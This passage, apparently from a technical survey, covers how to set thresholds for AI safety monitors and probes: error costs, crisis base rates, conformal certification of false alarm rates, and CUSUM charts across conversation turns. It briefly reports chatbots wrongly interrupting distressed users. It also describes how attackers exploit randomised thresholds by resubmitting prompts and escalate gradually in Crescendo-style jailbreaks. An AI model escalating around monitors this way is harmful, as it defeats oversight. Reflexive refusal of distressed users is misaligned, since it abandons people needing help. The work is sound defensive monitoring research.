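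The resulting cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. One cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually increased the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the options is uncertain.

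For some budgets, the policy with the lowest error would choose randomly between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn against this for misuse monitors, because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until it was checked against thresholds that let it through. Using the pair with the lowest overall error involves no random choice.

### How many people show signs of crisis

For a monitor that detects people in crisis, the base rate is a matter of public record, at least roughly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for ChatGPT:

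| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. These October 2025 figures appear to be the latest for the whole platform. OpenAI calls them initial and warns that they could change significantly, because small differences in measurement matter when events are this rare.

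The message figure for suicidal thoughts is one in 2,000, the same base rate as in the example above. With 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, about 4% of a monitor's alarms would again be correct. If the monitor had the same two rates when flagging users, where the base rate is 0.15%, about 12% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

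For a misuse monitor, most people in these rows are benign distressed users, so an alarm on one of them is false.

### What an unnecessary interruption costs

The evidence that interruptions hurt distressed people is mostly testimony. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, collects descriptions from users who relied on a chatbot for support until a safety response interrupted the conversation. They called the refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and some felt rejected. The paper argues that an abrupt refusal could isolate a severely distressed person, and so increase the physical danger it was meant to reduce. This is plausible, but nobody has established how often it happens.

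One user's forum post, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, describes a related problem. Suicide hotline messages kept appearing while the user was writing about their own past and not asking for help, and the interruptions made them angrier and more distressed. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a message that interrupts most people for only a few seconds can do much more harm to someone in distress.

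An interruption can also end a conversation that was helping. Anthropic analyzed Claude conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and personal advice, and found that users typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. They may not have been better off the next day, and the people who kept talking may have been those who found it useful. But if some of the improvement is real, users lose it when a false alarm ends the conversation.

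Some interventions are much milder. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By October it was also moving such conversations from other models to safer ones. The user still gets an answer, so a mistaken reroute probably does less harm than a mistaken refusal. But someone who has just disclosed something painful may notice if the new model writes in a different style.

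OpenAI estimated that its October model update reduced undesirable replies by 65–80% across several mental health areas. It judged the replies against its own guidelines, and the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of rerouting or measure what happened to users. The guidelines are also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

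Break reminders are milder still. OpenAI says that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended a chat within five minutes of a reminder, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). We can't tell how much effect the reminders had without knowing how many teenagers would have stopped anyway.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time, and when reviewers can't read every alarm, too many false ones cause them to miss real cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 alarms in the period covered by the earlier example. At a 1% false alarm rate there are 20,890 alarms, so reviewers who pick at random reach only about 215 of the 900 real cases. At a 0.05% rate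 they can read every alarm, including all 900 real cases.

### What a missed crisis costs

A miss can be far worse than any of this. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. We can't tell from one case what a different response would have changed. But when someone tells only a chatbot, nobody else is in a position to notice, so we can't assume that another person will step in and reduce the harm of a miss.

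Some products miss a crisis far more often than others. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared companion apps with general-purpose models. At the stage of suicidal thoughts, the companion apps referred the user to crisis help in 5.4% of trials and the general models in 82.9%. At the planning stage, the general models did so in 96.7%. The companion apps still produced about 60% as much sympathetic listening as the general models, so a warm reply is not evidence that the system has responded to the danger.

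Alerts to parents can also fail to arrive. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reported that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the tests, said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, as 凤凰网 also reports. Alerts arrived only for accounts that had weeks of sensitive conversations. If the delay explains the result, a lower threshold would not have helped.

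In other cases the threshold seems to have been part of the problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that some harmful content wasn't blocked because a classifier underestimated its severity, and describes adjusting thresholds in response.

### Milder responses at lower thresholds

The basic cost rule assumes one kind of intervention that prevents all the harm when it is correct. An operator with several responses can match each one to a different level of evidence. If a response costs f when it is unnecessary and prevents harm worth b when it is needed, it beats doing nothing when

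p / (1 − p) > f / b

Suppose a miss by a crisis monitor does 100 units of harm. Stopping the conversation to present crisis help does 1 unit of harm if the help is unnecessary and, on a generous assumption, prevents all 100 if it is needed. A banner with a helpline number does 0.02 units of harm if it is unnecessary and prevents 20 if it is needed. The banner is worthwhile once p, the probability that help is needed, exceeds 0.1%. Stopping the conversation is better than the banner once p/(1 − p) exceeds (1 − 0.02)/(100 − 20), or when p is above about 1.2%.

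| Probability of a crisis | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | None |
| 0.1–1.2% | Banner |
| Above 1.2% | Stop and present crisis help |

If the bell curves used earlier represent messages with and without a crisis, at least one of the two responses would reach 74% of crises. If stopping the conversation were the only response, it would reach 31% at its own best threshold. The banner would also appear on more than 8% of benign messages, often enough that people may start to ignore it. The harm from each mild response probably rises with how often such responses appear, which the formula leaves out.

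Anthropic uses a banner of this kind. According to its *Protecting well being of users*, the banner appears with the model's reply and offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline or local resources, drawn from a network that covers more than 170 countries. One of the standards in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is that a chatbot should persist more in recommending outside help when the user's disclosure is more severe. This standard comes from clinical guidance and training for people who work with those at risk. The paper measures how many refusals, up to ten, it takes before a chatbot stops recommending help.

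*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes a fuller system of graded responses, built for a Korean journaling app. The system reads text instead of activations, but the problem of setting thresholds is the same. A language model rates each diary entry from 1 to 5 for emotional intensity and for narrative drive. If both ratings are 1, the system shows crisis resources and logs an alert. If both are at least 4.5, it prepares only a gentle check-in, because high energy may be healthy absorption in a project or a sign of danger. A second model then reads the entry and can cancel the check-in. Three consecutive days with a check-in trigger the crisis response.

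Of only 36 entries from the live app, 32 triggered nothing, 4 triggered a check-in and none triggered the crisis response. Kim also wrote 91 synthetic entries for five invented people. One of these people was energetic and healthy, and none of that person's ten entries caused a false alarm. Ten entries are weak evidence, since a system that raises false alarms on 25% of such entries would still raise none in ten about 6% of the time.

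Another invented person slept two to four hours a night, spent impulsively, made grandiose plans and stopped taking medication. The system did nothing for eight consecutive days. The entries sounded cheerful, and their emotional intensity ratings never rose above 4.0. The healthy person's entries were rated between 3.5 and 4.5, so a lower intensity threshold would have flagged the healthy person too. The text contained evidence of danger that neither rating measured.

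Kim then added three tags, for sleep, grandiosity and spending. The smallest model still detected none of the eight days. A larger one detected five and raised one false alarm on the healthy person's ten entries. The largest, GPT-5, detected six and raised no false alarms. Analysing an entry cost $0.002 and took 3 seconds with the smallest model, compared with $0.045 and 75 seconds with the largest.

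Graded responses help most when the person in danger is the user. A helpline banner may help someone in crisis, but it won't stop an adversary who wants attack code. In misuse cases, b is close to zero for any response that still delivers the harmful answer, so the useful mild responses are a second check or a reply that leaves out the dangerous details.

### Can anyone measure these costs?

A critic of this approach can accept the algebra but reject the numbers put into it. Nobody knows how many unwanted hotline messages equal one missed suicide, and many people would say the question has no answer. The harm from a false alarm varies from person to person, and the harm from a miss depends on what the intervention would have achieved. Even the base rate is an estimate, and for misuse it is usually unpublished. If the values assigned to the two errors are invented, the formula can make an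 arbitrary choice look precise.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, even if the operator never states one. The operator can calculate this ratio from the error rates on either side of the threshold. For example, moving Reflection AI's cyberattack probe from its 1% setting to its 5% setting raised detection from 80.2% to 94.1% and false alarms from 0.98% to 5.44%. If one trace in 2,000 were harmful, the looser setting would catch 139 more harmful traces in every two million traces and raise about 89,000 more false alarms. Choosing it makes sense only if a miss is worse than about 640 false alarms.

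That reply seems right, but it shows only that the operator has made a trade, which other people can then inspect, and not which trade is correct. It is most useful for testing whether a disagreement about costs matters. In the earlier bell-curve example, moving the cost ratio from 10 to 1,000 raised detection from 5% to 74%, so people who disagree about costs would want very different monitors. If the two curves were six standard deviations apart instead of two, the same change would raise detection only from 98.3% to 99.8%, with false alarms below 0.1% throughout. Improving the score can therefore make the disagreement unimportant, even if surveys can't resolve it.

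When the score can't be improved enough, an operator may find it easier to agree on a limit for one kind of error than on how to weigh the two kinds against each other. In Overman and Bayati's method, the user specifies how much average loss on a safety measure is acceptable, and a calibration sample determines how often the primary model must hand over the decision. The limit still implies a relative weight for the two errors, but nobody has to state it in advance.

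## The third view: certify the false alarm rate from a calibration sample

An operator who promises to interrupt at most 1% of future benign conversations can only count false alarms in past ones, and the future rate may be higher. The third view is that the operator should set the threshold with a margin for this difference and be able to prove before launch that the margin is wide enough.

When a threshold is set with no margin, its true false alarm rate exceeds the limit about half the time, because the measured rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) generated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of them benign. For each data set they picked the lowest threshold that kept the measured false alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half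 of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

A false alarm rate slightly above its target can create a lot of extra work. For a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calculate that a false alarm rate of 1.5% instead of 1% means 750 unnecessary reviews a day instead of 500. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, studied a system that sends easy queries to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. On a mathematics benchmark, a threshold tuned on validation data let the cheap model fail more often than the operator allowed, while a certified threshold kept failures within the limit.

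### Why benign conversations are enough

The false alarm rate depends only on benign conversations, so an operator can certify it without any examples of attacks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) takes the equivalent approach for robots, setting the threshold using only the highest probe score from each successful run.

*Conf-Guard* (2026) calibrates on malicious conversations rather than the benign ones needed to bound false alarms. The goal is to limit the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed before the system halts them, and bounding such misses requires dangerous examples.

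The benign labels still have to be right, and mistakes in the two directions have different effects. If a dangerous conversation is included in the calibration set by mistake and scores high, the threshold ends up higher than necessary. The monitor then misses more dangerous conversations, but the false alarm bound still holds. Discarding benign conversations because they look worrying is worse, because the threshold ends up too low and the bound fails for the people whose conversations the reviewers threw out, who may well include distressed users. Bista and colleagues warn of a similar bias in security work, where an earlier filter had automatically cleared many of the examples treated as confirmed legitimate.

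### Conformal risk control: a bound on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts from a loss for each calibration example. For a monitor, the loss Lᵢ(t) can be 1 if benign conversation i scores above the threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It can also be a fraction, such as the share of the conversation's turns that the monitor would interrupt. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the threshold rises.

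Write R̂(t) for the average loss over the n calibration examples and α for the target. The rule is to use the lowest threshold that satisfies

(n/(n+1)) R̂(t) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

If the loss is 0 or 1 and k calibration conversations score above t, this condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The operator counts the next conversation as a false alarm, which adds 1 to k. With 999 benign conversations and a 1% target, k can be at most 9, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score, as in the earlier ranking example.

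To prove the bound, suppose the operator could also see the next benign conversation, and chose the lowest threshold t′ at which the average loss over all n + 1 conversations was at most α. This threshold depends only on which conversations are in the group, not on their order. Since the conversations are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at t′ is at most α. The real rule assigns the unseen conversation the maximum possible loss, so its threshold is never lower than t′. A higher threshold can't increase the loss, so the bound also holds for the threshold the operator actually uses.

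The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as over future conversations. An operator usually has one calibration set, and the resulting threshold has its own false alarm rate on future conversations. If the 999 scores are independent and have no ties, that rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution across calibration sets. Its mean is 1%, but 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and 46% give a rate above 1%.

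The same spread appears in an experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* on finding polyps in medical images, which used 1,000 calibration images and aimed to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

For a single launch, this guarantee adds little to an ordinary percentile, which also leaves nine of 999 conversations above the threshold. The average bound is more useful to an operator who runs many monitors or recalibrates often with fresh data, because thresholds that are too low then offset those that are too high.

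### High-probability control: a bound for one threshold

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, bound the true false alarm rate of the particular threshold that the operator will use. The operator chooses a second number, δ, the largest acceptable chance that the calibration set produces a threshold whose true rate exceeds the target. Setting δ = 5% gives a 95% certificate.

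For each threshold t, the method computes an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(t) that is at least the true rate R(t) with probability at least 1 − δ. It then picks the lowest t for which R̂⁺ is below α at t and at every higher threshold.

To see why this works, let t* be the threshold at which the true rate is exactly α. If the chosen threshold had a true rate above α, it would lie below t*, and under the rule R̂⁺(t*) would have to be below α. But the true rate at t* is α, so the confidence bound would be wrong there, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument uses the bound at only this one fixed threshold, so the operator can search through thousands of thresholds without correcting for multiple comparisons.

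The choice of confidence bound matters a great deal at low rates. The simplest one, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

R̂⁺(t) = R̂(t) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 999 conversations and δ = 5%, the added term is 3.9 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 1% target. Even with no false alarms, the operator would need about 15,000 conversations. For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which is the highest true rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few false alarms. With 999 conversations, this bound is 0.91% for four false alarms and 1.05% for five, so a threshold can produce at most four and still be certified. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates text monitors with the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also handles fractional losses but allows only three false alarms in this example.

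### Learn then Test: when a higher threshold isn't always safer

Conformal risk control gives no protection when the loss can rise as well as fall as the threshold increases. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The share of alarms that are false is one such loss. If a monitor raises nine true alarms and one false one, that share is 10%, but a higher threshold that keeps only one of each raises it to 50%. The damage that an activation cap does to ordinary replies may be another such loss, since a looser cap need not do less damage on every task.

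Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle such cases by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator lists candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, the hypothesis to reject is that the true rate exceeds α. If k of the n calibration conversations score above a candidate, its p-value is

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

The p-value for each candidate threshold is the probability of seeing as few false alarms as the calibration sample produced, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α. The procedure keeps the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests, and the operator can use any of them.

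The correction can make the test much stricter. With 100 candidates, the Bonferroni method divides the 5% equally and tests each candidate at 0.05%. With a 1% target and 999 conversations, a threshold then passes only if it raises at most one false alarm. If the operator expects higher thresholds to raise fewer false alarms, testing in a fixed sequence is better. The operator starts at the highest candidate, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. A threshold can then raise up to four false alarms and still pass, as before, but the operator must fix the order without looking at the calibration data.

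Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once. The robot study uses it to set limits on both false alarms and failures that the monitor doesn't flag early enough. If no threshold meets both limits, the procedure returns nothing.

### Order statistics: the same certificate from a ranked list

Tong and colleagues take their approach from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. Their rule needs only a sorted list of benign scores. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the probability that its true false alarm rate exceeds α is at most

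v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. To derive this, let q be the score that exactly a share α of benign conversations exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below q, and for that to happen at least k of the n calibration scores must fall below q. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the chance is a binomial sum. The rule picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.

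For 999 conversations, a 1% target and δ = 5%, v(994) is 6.7% and v(995) is 2.9%, so the threshold is the 995th-smallest score, which leaves four above it. The exact binomial bound gave the same answer because the two calculations are equivalent. Gao states the result in a third form for activation monitors, in which the true rate above the r-th highest of m scores follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or a lower one if there are ties. Statisticians used the same idea in the 1940s to find ranges that would contain most future measurements.

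In the worked example, the certificate lowers the average true false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% from 46% to 3%. But with the bell curves used earlier for ordinary and adversarial scores, moving from a 1% to a 0.5% false alarm rate also reduces detection from about 37% to 28%.

### How many conversations a bound needs

The extra margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table shows how many calibration false alarms each rule allows at a 1% target.

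| Benign conversations | Allowed by conformal risk control | Allowed by the 95% certificate | Average true rate under the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | No valid threshold | – |
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 999 | 9 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 | 0.84% |

If the calibration sample is too small, neither method can certify even its highest score as a threshold. For a sample of size n, conformal risk control requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α. The 95% certificate requires (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most 5%, because (1 − α)ⁿ is the probability that the sample contains no false alarms when the true rate is α.

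| Target false alarm rate | Smallest sample, conformal risk control | Smallest sample, 95% certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These minimum sample sizes are a poor choice in practice, because one unusual conversation then sets the threshold. Bista and colleagues measured how much thresholds vary by drawing calibration sets of different sizes for a phishing classifier with a target false alarm rate of 1%. With 100 legitimate emails, the false alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000, the average was the same but the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. They recommend collecting at least 1,000 examples and having humans review everything until then.

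When the sample is too small, the method should certify no threshold. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent benign units, fewer than the 29 that a 95% certificate needs even at a 10% false alarm target. In such cases the formulas set the threshold at its maximum or at infinity, so the monitor never triggers. Its false alarm rate is zero, which technically meets the target, but a crisis monitor in this state misses every crisis. An operator has to decide in advance whether to collect more benign conversations, accept a higher target or a lower confidence level, or send conversations to people for review until the sample is large enough.

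### Tied scores

The bounds remain valid when several conversations have the same score, as long as the monitor triggers only on scores strictly above the threshold. But ties can leave the operator with no good threshold. Suppose 12 of the 999 benign conversations have the maximum score of 1.00. With a threshold just below 1.00, the monitor would trigger on all 12, which is too many under either rule. With a threshold of 1.00, it would never trigger. Rounding a probe's output to two decimals could create this situation even when the activations are all different.

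Bista and colleagues show how large this drawback can be. They scored emails with three language models, training a small one, BERT, for the task and giving the other two only instructions. They set thresholds by applying the conformal rule to 2,000 legitimate emails, and compared these with thresholds tuned on validation data. All the thresholds targeted a 1% false alarm rate.

| Scoring model | Distinct scores | Tuned: false alarms | Tuned: detection | Conformal: false alarms | Conformal: detection |
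|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met its target every time. With GPT-4o, however, lowering the threshold to the next score would have raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1.5%, above the target. At the higher threshold, the monitor missed nearly half of the unwanted emails.

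The 4.0% false alarm rate for Claude's tuned threshold more likely came from tied scores than from sampling error. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a true rate of 4.0% should have produced about 68 false alarms there, but the target allowed only 17. The threshold probably landed on a score shared by a group of emails, and the classifier flagged them all. If so, some of the benefit credited to conformal calibration came from careful handling of ties, which doesn't require the theorem.

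Using a score with more distinct values improves detection more than using a better threshold rule. With GPT-4o's answers allowed to vary randomly, Bista and colleagues increased the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 by averaging three answers instead of using one. Detection under the conformal rule rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms at about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random draw. Attackers could exploit this by resubmitting requests, as they could with randomly chosen thresholds.

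### A valid threshold may still detect nothing

A bound on false alarms holds no matter how poor the probe is. In Gao's audit, one certified threshold detected none of 38 dangerous units. In the email study, the thresholds for the 1% and 0.1% false alarm targets were both valid, but Claude's scores detected 87.5% of unwanted emails at the 1% target and only 4.0% at the 0.1% target.

More calibration data can't fix this. It narrows the margin between the measured and the certified rate, but the probe still ranks conversations in the same order. Tong and colleagues note that more training examples, by contrast, can improve detection but don't affect the control of false alarms. An operator therefore needs a separate set of dangerous examples to measure detection, and a minimum detection rate that the monitor must meet. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o's scores at the 1% target because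 their detection rate is too low.

### What each bound assumes

| Procedure | What the loss must satisfy | What the examples must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Between 0 and 1; never rises with the threshold | Exchangeable |
| Upper confidence bound | Between 0 and 1; never rises with the threshold | Independent, from one distribution |
| Learn then Test | Between 0 and 1 | Independent, from one distribution |
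| Order-statistic rule | 0 or 1 | Independent, from one distribution |

All four require future benign conversations to come from the same source as the calibration set. Bates and colleagues point out that the bound holds even if the developer fitted the model on data from a different distribution, so a probe trained on synthetic conversations can still have a valid threshold for real ones. Weighted and adaptive conformal methods are meant to handle changes in the traffic itself.

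Independence is a stricter assumption than exchangeability, and Gao notes that exchangeability alone can't support a high-probability bound of this kind. Clusters of related conversations therefore undermine the certificate. If 999 conversations come from 100 people, the sample may fall far short of the 299 independent conversations required for a 1% certificate. Drawing one conversation per person avoids this problem but leaves 100 conversations, which is too few.

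### Choosing a probe on the calibration set

All of these results also assume that the operator fixed the score before looking at the calibration data. A developer can easily violate this assumption without noticing, for example by training ten probes, setting a threshold for each on the same 999 benign conversations, and deploying the one that catches the most attacks.

Suppose the ten probes are equally good and their benign scores vary independently. They differ only in their thresholds, so the probe that catches the most attacks is the one whose threshold happened to come out lowest, and it also has the highest actual false alarm rate. Under the 95% certificate, each probe has a 2.9% chance of a false alarm rate above the 1% limit, but the selected probe has about a 25% chance. Under conformal risk control, the selected probe's average false alarm rate is about 1.5% instead of 1%. Probes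 trained on the same model usually make similar errors, so the real effect should be smaller, but the guarantee no longer covers the selected probe.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, call this selection bias and cite a worst-case bound on the extra error, which grows roughly with √(ln(2M)/(2n)), where M is the number of candidate models and n is the number of calibration conversations. For ten probes and 999 calibration conversations, the full formula guarantees only that the false alarm rate is below about 5.8%. Selecting from a handful of probes with a very large calibration set weakens the guarantee only slightly, but selecting from thousands of combinations of layer, training run and scoring rule may leave no useful guarantee.

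The simplest remedy is to choose the probe on one part of the data and set the threshold on the other. With about 500 conversations left for calibration, the 1% certificate allows one false alarm. The operator can instead use Learn then Test on all ten probes at once, giving each a tenth of the 5% failure probability. This uses all 999 conversations for calibration, and a threshold passes with at most two false alarms. Liang and colleagues also offer a method that needs no split, because it includes the selection step in the exchangeability argument. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) recalibrates after the selection, but requires a selection rule that doesn't depend on the calibration data.

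The same problem arises when an operator tries a 1% target, finds the detection rate too low and moves to 2% using the same conversations, unless the plan included both targets from the start. Bista and colleagues give a safe order of work, in which the operator trains the scorer, validates it, freezes it, calibrates it on separate benign examples and then deploys it. After any change to the model or its prompt, the operator has to score a fresh benign sample and set the threshold again.

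## The fourth view: judge the course of a conversation with control charts and sequential tests

A person who wants something dangerous from a model can start with harmless questions and escalate gradually until the model complies, as in a Crescendo attack. No single message has to look alarming. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites success rates above 90% for several attacks of this kind. The fourth view is that the monitor should track the score from turn to turn and raise an alarm when the sequence of scores would be unlikely in a benign conversation.

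Some evidence suggests that signs of danger build up in activations over time. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that jailbreaks push activations steadily towards a malicious region while the model writes its reply, instead of producing isolated spikes. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that a harmfulness direction separated attacks from benign conversations poorly in early turns and much better in later ones. Removing the conversation history generally lowered the AUROC.

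That last result also counts against this view. The model processes the whole conversation at every turn, so its activations at turn ten already depend on the previous nine. A good probe's score may therefore already combine much of the evidence that a control chart would accumulate across turns.

Drift may not be gradual. *ContextEcho* (2026) used a language model judge to measure how far 23 models departed from their usual manner in long coding sessions. The departure often appeared early and then persisted. A chart that accumulates evidence can still catch an early, lasting change, but a monitor that compares each turn with the one before can detect it only when it occurs. *NeuroFilter* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind called "activation velocity", the change in activations from one turn to the next.

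### Shewhart limits, EWMA and CUSUM

Control charts come from manufacturing, where they show when a process has moved off target. To use one here, an operator first standardises each turn's score s with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of benign turns:

zₜ = (sₜ − μ)/σ

A Shewhart chart looks only at the current turn and usually triggers when z is above 3. This is the three-sigma limit.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is the moving average introduced earlier, applied to turns:

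Eₜ = λzₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, starting from 0

If the turns are independent, the long-run standard deviation of E is √(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2 this is 1/3, so a three-sigma limit on E is 1.0.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess over an allowance k and never falls below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from 0

The chart triggers when C exceeds a limit h. In a benign conversation, the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero, so only a run of raised scores can push it up. Bourazas's university lectures, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), give k = δ/2 as the best choice for detecting a rise of δ standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, no other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that rise faster.

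### A 15-turn conversation

In this invented conversation, the first three turns are ordinary. From turn 4 on, the scores average 1, a rise of one standard deviation. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2, and the CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Turn | Score z | EWMA (limit 1.0) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
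| 6 | 1.5 | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.93 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 0.92 | **5.5** |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 6.0 |

The highest single score is 1.7, so no score comes close to the three-sigma limit. The CUSUM triggers at turn 13, the tenth turn of the rise. The EWMA comes close to its limit but doesn't trigger. If the rise continued, the average would hover around 1.0 and probably cross the limit soon, but it can never exceed the highest score it has averaged, however long the conversation lasts. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues that this ceiling makes weighted averages unsuitable for scoring multi-turn attacks.

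The usual measure of a chart is its average run length, the mean number of turns before it triggers. This should be long for benign conversations and short after the monitor's score rises. For a Shewhart chart, it is 1 divided by the chance of triggering on any one turn. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives 370 for three-sigma limits on both sides, so an upper limit alone has an average run length of about 741. The CUSUM figures below come from tables that the software company SAS publishes, and the other three-sigma figures follow from the normal curve.

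| Chart | No rise | Rise of 0.5 | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 | Rise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limit | 741 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 335 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM raises false alarms less often than the three-sigma limit and detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast. The three-sigma limit is slightly faster at detecting a rise of three standard deviations. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both.

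The CUSUM is also less sensitive to a single high score. A turn that scores 3.2 in an otherwise ordinary conversation crosses the three-sigma limit, but it adds only 2.7 to the sum, and later turns bring the sum back down.

### What the run lengths assume

The figure of 741 assumes that benign scores follow a normal curve, on which 0.135% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Without that assumption, the best general bound is Cantelli's inequality:

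P(z ≥ 3) ≤ 1/(1 + 3²) = 10%

Some distributions reach this bound. If one benign turn in ten scores 3 and the other nine score −1/3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A monitor that gives high scores to one harmless subject and low scores to everything else would produce roughly this distribution. In the worst case, a three-sigma limit therefore triggers on one benign turn in ten instead of one in 741.

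The run lengths also assume that turns are independent, but people tend to stay on a subject. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM designed to run 200 observations between false alarms runs only 38 when each deviation carries over half of the previous one.

Distressed users pose a harder problem, because an emotional subject can shift the mean when nothing has gone wrong. Besides the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues tracked drift along the direction in which the personas in their study varied most, and they detected it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy. If higher scores mean more suspicion, scores in those conversations often started high or rose as the conversation continued, while scores in coding conversations generally stayed level.

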